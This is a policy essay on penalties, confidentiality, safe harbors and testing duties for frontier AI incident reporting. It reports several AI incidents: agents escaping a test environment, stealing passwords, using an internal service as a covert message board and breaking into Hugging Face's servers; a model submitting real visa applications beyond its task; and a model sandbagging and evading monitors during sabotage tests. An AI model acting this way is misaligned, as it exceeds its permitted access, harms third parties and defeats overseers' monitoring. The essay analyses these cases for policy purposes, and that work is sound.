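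The EPA had a reason to deny reductions for violations that caused or risked serious harm, since the public may resent leniency toward a company that poisoned a river. In frontier AI, though, officials most need reports of such violations. They can reduce the penalty for a developer that reports one and still make it pay more than a developer that reports a minor breach, because the ordinary penalty can be larger for a more harmful violation.

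### When a confession is misleading

A company could also admit one inconvenient fact to help conceal another. Suppose the developer admits that it switched off its monitoring and pays $20 million, but doesn't disclose the dangerous capability so that it can launch on time. If officials discover this and merely cancel the discount, the developer pays another $80 million. If the probability of detection is 0.2, that adds $16 million to its expected costs, much less than the $42 million it saves by avoiding a delay.

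The developer must therefore also face a concealment penalty of at least $130 million in this case. The usual $210 million would be enough if the partial report had no effect on the investigation. But a detailed confession may convince officials that they have found everything. If the report cuts the detection probability to 0.1, the penalty has to be at least $340 million, so knowingly misleading reports should carry a larger penalty than silence.

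Proving that a company meant to mislead can be difficult, as the patent cases showed. A developer that carelessly left out a required fact could lose its discount for that fact without paying the higher penalty. To impose the higher penalty, officials would need evidence such as an internal draft that contained the missing result or a message asking someone to remove it.

### The safe harbor for auditors

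In much of the discussion about AI, "safe harbor" means protection for outside evaluators rather than for developers that report first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for auditors and researchers who test models in good faith. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine, and may fear that if they publish bad news and the developer's share price falls, they will be sued. Researchers may lose their accounts if their tests break a developer's terms of service. The proposal would protect them from both, and developers could offer much of this protection by contract without waiting for a new law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators.

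Neither proposal would reduce the penalty for a developer that reports on itself, but the auditing paper's conditions for auditors are a useful comparison. Auditors would have to follow accepted practices, disclose their findings responsibly and avoid stealing or misusing sensitive information. They would not get blanket immunity, and Brundage and colleagues warn against a "liability gap" in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm. A discount for developers should likewise reduce what they owe the state without reducing victims' claims for their actual losses.

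Developers that report their own violations need more certainty about their protection than auditors do. Under the auditing proposal, officials or courts could decide after a dispute whether an auditor had met the conditions, and an auditor who follows published testing rules can be fairly confident about the result. A developer about to confess to a $100 million violation has more to lose and needs to know the penalty beforehand. Its lawyers could ask officials anonymously and get a binding answer, as some competition authorities allow for companies considering leniency.

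Protecting auditors would also make the developer's discount work better. If outside tests raised the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the smallest sufficient concealment penalty would fall from $210 million to $105 million. The state could then charge a confessing developer $40 million for the underlying violation instead of $20 million, without giving it a reason to stay silent.

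## Protecting what a report says from being used against its author

A discount for reporting first reduces what a developer owes the state, but it doesn't stop people harmed by its model from suing or newspapers from covering the story. A developer might save $80 million in penalties by reporting and then face a $300 million lawsuit in which its own report is the main exhibit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists legal liability and damage to reputation among the main obstacles to reporting. Liability may become a bigger obstacle. A House Democrat has drafted a bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

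Fear of lawsuits also affects what companies write down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. They reported in 2023 that lawyers often tell the investigators of a breach not to produce a written report, or to leave out recommendations, in case an opponent obtains it in a lawsuit. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, a judge ordered the bank to give its investigators' report to the customers who were suing. If a developer's safety team describes four dangerous trials only by phone, officials and the engineers who have to fix the model have less to check later.

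### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and the hospital reports the mistake to a health agency. Confidentiality stops a newspaper from getting the report from the agency. Preserved privilege lets the hospital show the agency its lawyer's memo without having to show it to the patient later. A use limit stops the patient's lawyer from reading the report to a jury. Immunity stops the patient from suing over the dose at all.

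The earlier formula gives a rough value for each protection. Suppose reporting a problem costs the $50 billion developer $42 million in delay and lost sales, and the people it harmed have lost $300 million. If it stays silent, they have a one-in-five chance of discovering the problem and winning, so it expects to pay them $60 million. The table shows how large the concealment penalty must be as each protection is added to those above it. The chances in the second column are assumptions.

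| Protection | Chance that victims win after a report | Expected damages | Smallest sufficient concealment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $270 million | $1.26 billion |
| Confidentiality | 70% | $210 million | $960 million |
| Preserved privilege | 60% | $180 million | $810 million |
| Use limit | 30% | $90 million | $360 million |
| Immunity | 0% | Nothing | None |

With immunity, the developer would report even if there were no fine, because reporting would free it from $60 million in expected damages. But its victims would get nothing, and it would have less reason to prevent the harm. With a use limit, the victims would get $90 million in expected damages. That is more than they would get if the developer stayed silent, because officials can tell them that something happened, even if the victims can't quote the report in court.

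### The AI Incident Reporting Act, clause by clause

The AI Incident Reporting Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains the first three protections but not immunity.

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set up procedures for protecting sensitive information, and nobody could obtain a report through the Freedom of Information Act or a similar state law. However, the Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to tell them about any supplemental report. A developer that mainly fears bad publicity might still worry, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could describe the incident on the House floor.

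*Privilege.* Submitting a report would not waive trade secret protection, the privilege for communications with lawyers, or the protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit. Without this rule, a developer that gave officials its lawyers' analysis could lose the privilege, because most federal appeals courts hold that a company that shows a privileged document to one agency can no longer withhold it from anyone else.

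Nobody could introduce the report as evidence, demand a copy during a lawsuit or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The same would apply to drafts and other material created solely to prepare the report. The wording closely follows a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The protection covers only the developer, so prosecutors could apparently use the report against an executive personally. That weakens the protection, because executives decide whether to report.

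No federal, state or local government could use the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. California's attorney general, for example, couldn't build a consumer protection case on it. Agencies could still use it to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. This exception could cause disputes, because an order to pause a dangerous model both responds to a risk and regulates the developer.

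*Enforcing the duty to report.* Officials could also use a report to check whether the developer had obeyed the reporting law and penalize it if it hadn't. This exception is essential because officials would need the report itself to prove that it was false, for example if a developer reported no dangerous results in twenty trials but its logs recorded four. But the exception covers only the bill's own requirements. Read literally, the bill would stop prosecutors from using a deliberately false report to charge the developer under the general federal criminal statute on lying to agencies. Drafters could fix this by adding one sentence that allows such charges.

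*Liability.* The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case with information obtained independently of the report.

### What a victim could still prove

Suppose a developer's agents steal passwords and use one to break into a hospital's network. The hospital cancels two days of operations and loses $3 million. The developer reports the break-in to the Commerce Department within the seven-day deadline. Its report quotes an engineer's warning from May that the agents could reach the internet. If the hospital sued under the bill's rules, it could use much of the evidence behind the report.

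| Evidence | Could the hospital use it? |
|---|---|
| The report and its drafts | No |
| A timeline that staff wrote only for the report | No |
| The engineer's message from May | Yes, because it existed before the report |
| The agents' original logs | Yes, for the same reason |
| A memo written both to guide repairs and to prepare the report | Yes, because the report was not its sole purpose |
| The engineer's sworn testimony | Yes, about what she saw, but not about what she told the company's lawyers |
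| The hospital's own server records | Yes |

The hospital, like Hugging Face, might not know at first whose agents had broken in. If an official used the report to warn the hospital that a particular developer's agents had its passwords, the developer could argue that the report led to everything the hospital found afterwards.

Criminal courts have faced this problem for decades. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who force someone to testify under immunity must later prove that their evidence came from another source. An appeals court overturned Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions because his televised testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The AI bill doesn't specify who would have to prove where evidence came from. If the hospital had to, a developer could attach thousands of pages of logs to its report and then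 dispute the origin of every page.

A clearer rule would let victims use any document that existed before the report, however they learned about it. The law could also require developers to notify the people and companies they had harmed, as state laws on data breaches do. The notice would be separate from the report, so victims could rely on it.

### California's exemption and aviation's confidential reports

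California gives developers much less protection. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* explains that SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. State officials can still share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must consider trade secrets and security. SB 53 has no use limit like the one in the federal bill, so the hospital could sue and demand the developer's own copy of a report, and the attorney general could use the report as evidence against the developer.

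Aviation has a much older system. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. Since 1976, NASA has collected the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details, returns a dated slip to the pilot as proof of filing, and publishes the lessons. NASA passes on information about accidents and crimes, but the FAA can't use anything else in the reports to punish anyone.

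A report can also spare a pilot a penalty when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot drifts below the assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the license if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
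- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

Filing a report takes a pilot a few minutes and doesn't make punishment more likely. The burden of reporting in the formula is therefore close to zero, so the system works without any penalty for silence. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar voluntary, anonymized database for AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents. The database could work well for the thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but it would be less suitable for frontier developers because there are so few of them. For example, anyone who followed the news could have guessed which company's agents had taken over a German wiki, even from an anonymized report.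 Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to infer a developer's identity from its tests, and they would give governments the names anyway.

The conditions for waiving penalties would also exclude many of the reports officials most need. A developer that deliberately switched off its monitoring to save $15 million would not qualify for a waiver, and neither would one whose agents had caused the equivalent of an accident. These exclusions are tolerable in aviation because wreckage is hard to hide and other investigators examine it.

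### Protecting predictions from investors' lawsuits

Securities law offers a different kind of protection, for predictions. Companies used to worry that shareholders would sue if sales fell short of a forecast. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements. Investors can't win damages over a forecast if the company identified it as one and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. Several appeals courts treat either condition as enough, so good warnings can protect even a forecast that executives knew was false.

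The safe harbor could cover a developer's statement that it expects its next model to be safe enough to release, but not a statement that no agent escaped last month, because that describes the past. The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act. It also excludes initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public.

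In a 2001 study of 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies, the accounting researchers Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson tested whether the change made companies more open. More companies issued sales and earnings forecasts in the year after the law passed, and each issued more of them. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of lawsuits, as we would expect if the law caused it. But the law applied to all listed companies at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

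In a 2009 study of 827 investor lawsuits over disclosure, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that companies gave investors less information after being sued, even though the safe harbor was available. Managers apparently concluded that speaking had got them into trouble. Both studies concern voluntary statements, which a company can stop making. They suggest that legal protection encourages disclosure, but that recently sued companies may not trust it.

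Companies also learned to attach long lists of standard warnings to their forecasts. In *Asher v. Baxter International* (2004), a federal appeals court let investors sue Baxter, a medical products company whose warnings had stayed the same while its problems changed. The judges thought Baxter might have known about more important risks and left them out. Courts can penalize outdated warnings, but companies can still protect themselves by listing every risk they can think of. An AI law that protected any report with enough caveats would probably lead developers to do the same.

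A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users. Its parent company, Alphabet, kept quiet and told investors that its risks hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million.

Lawmakers who rely on these disclosures should watch a change the SEC proposed in May 2026. In a comment letter, law professor Georgiev (2026) said the proposal would let about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed leave risk factors out of their periodic reports. Smaller listed AI companies could be among them.

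### The safety threshold in Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) covered the length of the filing's warnings, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quoted one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz called such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and thought this one played down the danger. But two weeks later, the filing contained a specific new fact about safety.

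Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year, and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

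Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said only that this model was not considered to have met the threshold. Investors therefore seem to have been the main intended audience for an important safety fact, which suggests that securities law helped prompt its disclosure.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. If the company had left out a required material fact and the share price fell 10% when the fact emerged, buyers could claim up to about $6.1 billion without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. The safe harbor doesn't protect Anthropic's predictions, because this is an initial public offering.

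These damages would mostly repay buyers what they overpaid. In Dye's model of a seller hiding a defect, repayment alone doesn't deter concealment unless detection is certain. But directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, which gives them a reason to insist on disclosure.

Other pressures may have contributed. The evaluation group METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on November 5, and the SEC's staff often ask for changes to a prospectus. Anthropic had also said it would soon publish more about the trend. We can't tell how much of the disclosure was due to fear of lawsuits.

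The AI Incident Reporting Act might not have required this disclosure. It covers evidence that a model "has demonstrated the ability" to speed up AI research, whereas Anthropic based its decision largely on expectations. However, the filing gives little of the evidence behind the decision. According to Zinner, it doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. Securities law also bases disclosure on what matters to investors, and a developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to file a prospectus.

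### Secrecy and free speech

The main objection to confidential reports is that they can leave other people in danger. The AI Incident Reporting Act would allow the Secretary to use a report to prevent harm, but would not require anyone to warn victims or rival developers with the same weakness. The TWA crash shows what can happen when only one company in an industry learns of a hazard.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October, so any developer running similar tests could check for the same problem.

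The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defense official in charge of designing a reporting process. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a policy might reassure a developer about federal regulators, but it would not stop a hospital or a state attorney general from suing, and the next administration could reverse it. Only a statute could provide the use limits in the House bill.

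Requiring developers to publish everything would raise a different legal problem, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to give purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, but they are more suspicious of rules that require opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

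Keeping reports confidential doesn't remove the problem. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a California rule that required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, even though the assessments would have gone only to the state. An AI reporting law is therefore safest when it requires developers to report facts, such as when an agent escaped, which systems it reached and how many trials gave dangerous results. A developer could more easily challenge a duty to publish its opinion on whether its model might cause a catastrophe.

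### Full facts for officials, a summary for the public

Two-tier reporting is a compromise in which the developer gives officials the full facts and the public a summary. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for "transparent and tiered disclosure". Kolt and colleagues propose an extra tier for other developers and independent experts. Both groups, like governments, would receive information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but developers would have to contribute reports of their own to get it. Only governments would learn how a company had trained its model.

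After the hospital break-in, for example, officials would receive the logs, the stolen passwords and the developer's name. Other developers would learn which weakness the agents had exploited, so they could check their own systems. The hospital would get a direct warning. A few weeks later, once the developer had fixed the weakness, the public would learn that agents had broken into a hospital and what the developer had changed.

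A summary can easily become a half-truth. For example, a developer could summarize the takeover of the German wiki as "unintended edits to a third-party website" and leave out the tips on evading human monitors. Officials should compare each summary with the full report before publication, and a misleading summary should carry its own penalty. The use limit must let officials cite the full report when they impose that penalty.

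Lawmakers can also make a report public but keep it out of court. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about why planes crash, but federal law bars anyone from using the Board's report in a lawsuit for damages. Victims' lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings, but they have to argue the cause themselves. The same rule for AI would let rivals and the public read the official explanation of an incident, but no one could use it as evidence against the developer in such a lawsuit.

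This protection would not shield the developer from bad publicity. If a public summary cost the $50 billion developer another $20 million in sales, reporting would cost it $62 million instead of $42 million. With a detection probability of 0.2 and no damages at stake, the smallest penalty sufficient to deter concealment would then rise from $210 million to $310 million.

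## Keeping penalties from discouraging safety tests

American landlords and home sellers must disclose any lead paint they know about in a house built before 1978, but federal law doesn't make them test for it. An owner who suspects the paint is dangerous may prefer not to test it, because a positive result could lower the price of the house.

AI developers could make the same choice. The concealment penalties discussed so far apply to facts that a developer knows. If it skips the test that would have revealed a dangerous capability, it has nothing to report, and F in the formula is zero.

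### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) model sellers that can test their products for free, and find that a seller will avoid testing and disclosing only if disclosure is mandatory. If disclosure is voluntary, customers know that any seller could have tested, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result, and sellers test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a law-abiding seller that says nothing hasn't tested, so they assume its product is average rather than bad.

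In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) studied companies that must pay for their tests. Suppose 100 developers each sell a different AI model. Half the models are dangerous, and nobody can tell which without testing. A developer earns $100 million if customers learn that its model is safe, $25 million if they learn that it is dangerous, and $56 million if they think the chances are even. Fifty developers can run the test for $10 million, and the other 50 can't afford it.

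If disclosure is mandatory, a developer that tests earns either $100 million or $25 million, which averages $62.5 million. That is only $6.5 million more than it earns without testing, so no developer spends $10 million on a test, and customers learn nothing.

If disclosure is voluntary, all 50 developers that can afford to test do so. About 25 get good results and publish them, and the other 25 keep quiet. Customers can't distinguish these 25 from the 50 that never tested. Of the 75 silent developers, 50 have dangerous models, so customers assume a silent developer's model has a two-thirds chance of being dangerous, and each silent developer earns $44 million. A developer that tests earns $72 million on average, $28 million more than it would without testing.

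Customers therefore learn about 25 safe models they would otherwise have known nothing about, but 25 developers knowingly sell dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society. If the test cost $5 million, the 50 developers would run it under both rules, and mandatory disclosure would be better because it would also expose the dangerous models.

The result assumes that customers can't see who has tested but can trust a published test result, and that the government can't order the right tests. If it could, Polinsky and Shavell write, requiring disclosure would clearly be desirable. The two disclosure rules would have the same effect if developers had to compensate customers for every harm, even when they had been careful, because customers would then no longer care how risky a model was.

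Less testing isn't always harmful. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that people spend too much on gathering information when disclosure is voluntary, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that this result assumes the seller and buyer know equally little before the seller investigates. When sellers already know more than buyers, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result. AI developers are usually in that position, because they have watched a model train for months before they run formal safety tests.

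These models also leave out two features of frontier AI. First, the harm may fall on people other than the customers, so customers might pay just as much for an AI model that nobody has tested for its ability to help make biological weapons. Second, developers have their own reasons to test. A company that wants to sell an AI model to security firms has to measure how well the model hacks. Tests of whether a model deceives its operators are less useful for marketing, so a disclosure rule would probably discourage those tests more.

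### The cost of finding out

The $50 billion developer from the earlier examples would lose $42 million by reporting a dangerous capability. Suppose a test for that capability costs $2 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding it. Without a concealment penalty, the developer could hide a bad result at no cost. With the $210 million penalty and a detection probability of 0.2, a bad result has an expected cost of $42 million whether the developer reports it or hides it. The test's expected cost is therefore $6.2 million, including the $2 million to run it.

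A penalty above $210 million wouldn't discourage testing any further, because the developer could report and lose only $42 million. But a developer has more reason to avoid the test if it strongly suspects that its model has the capability. If it thinks the chance is even, testing has an expected cost of $23 million.

Officials can deter developers from skipping tests with a much smaller fine than they need for hidden results, because a missing test is easier to notice. If every developer had to file its results before launch, officials would almost always notice when one didn't. A $44 million fine for skipping the test would then be enough to deter even a developer certain of failing, since testing would cost it $2 million and reporting the failure another $42 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low in all of these cases.

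### Learning from required drug studies

The FDA has long ordered drug companies to look for harms in their own products. Since 2007, it has been able to require new safety studies of a drug already on sale. When it approved the gout drug Uloric in 2009, it required a large trial of the drug's effects on the heart. The trial found 15 heart-related deaths for every 1,000 patients treated for a year, compared with 11 among patients taking an older drug. The FDA added its strongest warning to the label in 2019.

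Many required studies are slow, and some never start. Steven Woloshin and three colleagues reported in 2017 on 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had agreed to in 2009 and 2010. After five or six years, companies had finished just over half and hadn't started about a fifth.

Another group of studies tests drugs that the FDA approved early, based on limited evidence. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found 104 drug applications with incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of these applications, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. These trials mainly test whether a drug works, but a company has a similar reason to delay them, since a bad result could end the drug's sales.

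The fines are small compared with the cost of the research. The FDA can seek up to $250,000 for a violation and, if the company ignores a warning, up to $10 million in one proceeding. A large trial can cost more than $100 million. The FDA also has less leverage after approval, because taking a useful drug off the market hurts patients. Congress partly addressed this in 2022 by letting the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval.

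AI developers replace their models within months, so a study due in five years would come too late to be useful. A testing rule for AI should require the main results before launch, or before staff start using the model if internal use could be dangerous. Developers could then repeat some tests as people find new ways to use the model.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies with the most powerful models to test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior, and to document the results. SB 53 requires large developers to follow testing plans that they write themselves, and it doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a plan. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause grave harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom was wrong to reject SB 1047 for a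 narrower bill, according to Pho. OpenAI's August proposal to make California developers monitor models in training would also require them to look for problems. Fortune (2026) reported that the company wanted the rules to go beyond reporting.

The weakness of any such duty is that somebody has to choose the tests. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but don't have to try a heavier one or check how long the cables last. An AI law that named particular questions about viruses would soon have the same problem, and developers could train their models to do well on those questions.

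Companies that choose their own tests may also reveal too little. *Test Design*, an economic study of certification, finds that sellers who choose what information to provide are likely to favor simple pass/fail tests. A developer might report only that its model was "below the threshold", without revealing that it gave dangerous help in four of twenty trials. Officials could set minimum tests, update them often, and require developers to report the number of trials, every result and how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers.

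### The missing risk ratings at OpenAI

OpenAI's recent releases have led to a dispute over what counts as a missing assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires it to write and follow. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological, nuclear, and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and it describes three tiers of risk for each except manipulation.

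In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project was especially concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test environment.

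OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for hacking ability. OpenAI called that policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how the company's practices align with legal requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control.

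The newer framework contains wording that supports each side. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Yet it states without qualification that it estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and documents its risk assessments in the transparency reports that California requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes many tests of whether the model stays within its instructions, so the company did look for relevant behavior. It may also have assigned tiers internally, but the card's change log, which runs to September 29, has no entry for adding tiers.

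There is no public record of a ruling by California officials on the complaint. If they upheld all three allegations and a court treated each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over whether OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for all models with high hacking ability, or only for those that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI favored the second interpretation but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* describes a potentially simpler case, in which the group said missing transparency reports might put SpaceXAI in breach of California law.

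Penalizing developers for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. If the maximum fine rose to $44 million and companies could still word their frameworks however they liked, they would probably qualify their commitments with phrases like "where practicable". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The department could require a rating for each listed risk, or a written reason for leaving it out.

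### Assuming that an untested model is dangerous

Another approach is to treat a model as dangerous until its developer has tested it. OpenAI's framework describes something similar. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence that it had, because it couldn't rule this out.

A law could require an untested model to have the same safeguards as a dangerous one. If those safeguards cost the $50 billion developer $42 million, a $2 million test would be worth paying for unless the developer was more than 95% sure that the test would find the capability. In that case, the model would almost certainly need the safeguards anyway.

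The assumption that an untested model is dangerous has to place some burden on the developer. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn customers about certain harmful chemicals unless they can show that exposure is low enough. A warning sign is cheap, so many businesses put one up without testing, and customers learn to ignore the signs. If an AI developer only had to label its model "potentially dangerous", it would probably skip testing too. Developers could also avoid safeguards by running an easy test, so officials would have to decide which tests were good enough to clear a model.

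### Protecting results that testers provoke

Developers will test more readily if a bad result doesn't itself lead to a fine. Lawmakers could specify that a dangerous capability found in a good-faith test is not a violation if the developer reports it and takes precautions. This protection wouldn't make up for sales lost by delaying a launch. A company might also describe an accident as a test to qualify.

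SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already protect one kind of test result by not requiring an incident report when a model is deceptive in a test designed to provoke deception. The exclusion is sensible because testers often tell a model to misbehave. If a company had to report every such result to the government within 72 hours, it would have a reason to use tests less likely to provoke deception.

But these tests can also produce the first warning of a serious problem. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. Testers had mostly instructed it to evade them, and in other tests it was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety rules. Even so, officials would want to know that a method of supervising AI agents was becoming less reliable.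 OpenAI published the finding, but a developer that discovered the same thing about a model it used only in-house might not have to file an incident report.

The developer's scheduled reports should cover some of these findings. In California, a large developer's transparency report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. But a summary can leave out a particular result, and the evaluation exclusion removes the deadline that would otherwise require the developer to report it promptly.

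The exclusion applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still have to report losing control of a model during a test. ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not cover a model that deceived OpenAI during it. To prevent arguments afterwards, developers should record the purpose of each test before it starts.

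Lawmakers could keep excluding test results from urgent incident reports and still require developers to include them in their next confidential summary. Developers would have to file an urgent report if the model went beyond what the testers had asked. For example, if testers told a model to hide a flaw in some software and it did so, the result could wait for the summary. If the model also deleted the test logs without being told to, the developer would have to report that at once.

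### When a company knows

Testing and monitoring achieve little if the people who see a warning don't pass it on. General Motors engineers knew about problems with an ignition switch for years before the company recalled the cars in 2014. The defect could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and a compensation fund linked it to 124 deaths. An internal investigation found that different groups each had some of the information but hadn't put it together. The company paid $35 million for reporting the defect late.

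OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes something similar in the weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw an agent using the improvised message board and getting internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the company's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the test's agents were using Artifactory, the internal software service, as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

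After the agents crashed Artifactory on July 4, investigators discovered that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. But the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and four days later agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

A rule that covers what a developer "knew or should have known" would prevent developers from relying on this kind of ignorance, but it would also lead to arguments over what was obvious at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the technical report's statement that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post on the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have", which would be much more useful to a prosecutor.

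OpenAI also estimated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had monitors in May and June but didn't run them on these tests. Under a "should have known" rule, a court would have to decide whether a careful developer would have switched them on. That is hard to judge without an industry standard, and the decision to leave them off is easier to criticize after a disaster.

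Courts have a stricter test for people who deliberately avoid the truth. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge because the company believed a patent probably existed and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An AI developer that canceled a test because early results looked bad might meet this standard. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its leaders did this.

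When employees do know something, lawmakers have to decide whether the company knows it too. Existing rules differ widely:

- *Responsible individuals.* In many fraud cases, courts look for one person, such as the executive who made a statement, who knew that it was false.
- *Capable employees.* The US Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as having information once it reaches an employee who should be able to see its significance. It normally allows five working days for the news to reach the person responsible for reporting.
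- *Combined knowledge.* In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals, which the bank hadn't reported.
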